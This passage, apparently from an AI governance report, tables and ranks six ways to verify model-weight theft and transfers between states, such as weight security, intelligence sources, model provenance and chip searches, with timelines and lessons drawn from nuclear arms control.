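| 1 | Weight security that partners can check | New thefts, and gifts by the host government | Earlier copies and published models | One to five years, probably longer against the best attackers |
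| 2 | Intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews | Transfers that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams | Available now or within a year |
| 3 | A verified history for every model on declared chips | Large-scale use of a copied model | Copies on hidden chips | One to four years for matching models; longer to cover most chips |
| 4 | Searches for undeclared chips | Large hidden data centres | A room with 16 chips | Partly available, but enforcement is weak |
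| 5 | A duty to report theft | Thefts that victims notice and admit | Secret sales, gifts and unnoticed thefts | Could start as soon as states agree |
| 6 | Export licences for weights | Transfers by companies that obey the law | Theft | Drafted and abandoned in the United States |

Weight security comes first because it is the only measure on the list that can prevent someone from copying the weights. A developer could also secure its weights without an agreement, but its rivals would then have to trust its claim that it had done so.

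Intelligence and human sources rank second because they supplied the decisive leads in Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea. Someone mainly worried about a country using a stolen model throughout its economy might reasonably rank model histories higher, since use on that scale would need a lot of chips. Theft reports are weak on their own, but they would make intelligence and model comparisons much more useful because people would know what to look for.

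Governments can start before the best measures are ready. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. For copied models, the first agreement could include the right to ask where a model came from and to interview the people who run it, even if the hardware to check their answers is years away. Adding such rights later could be slow. The IAEA took four years to develop the Additional Protocol, and states with something to hide could then decline to sign it.
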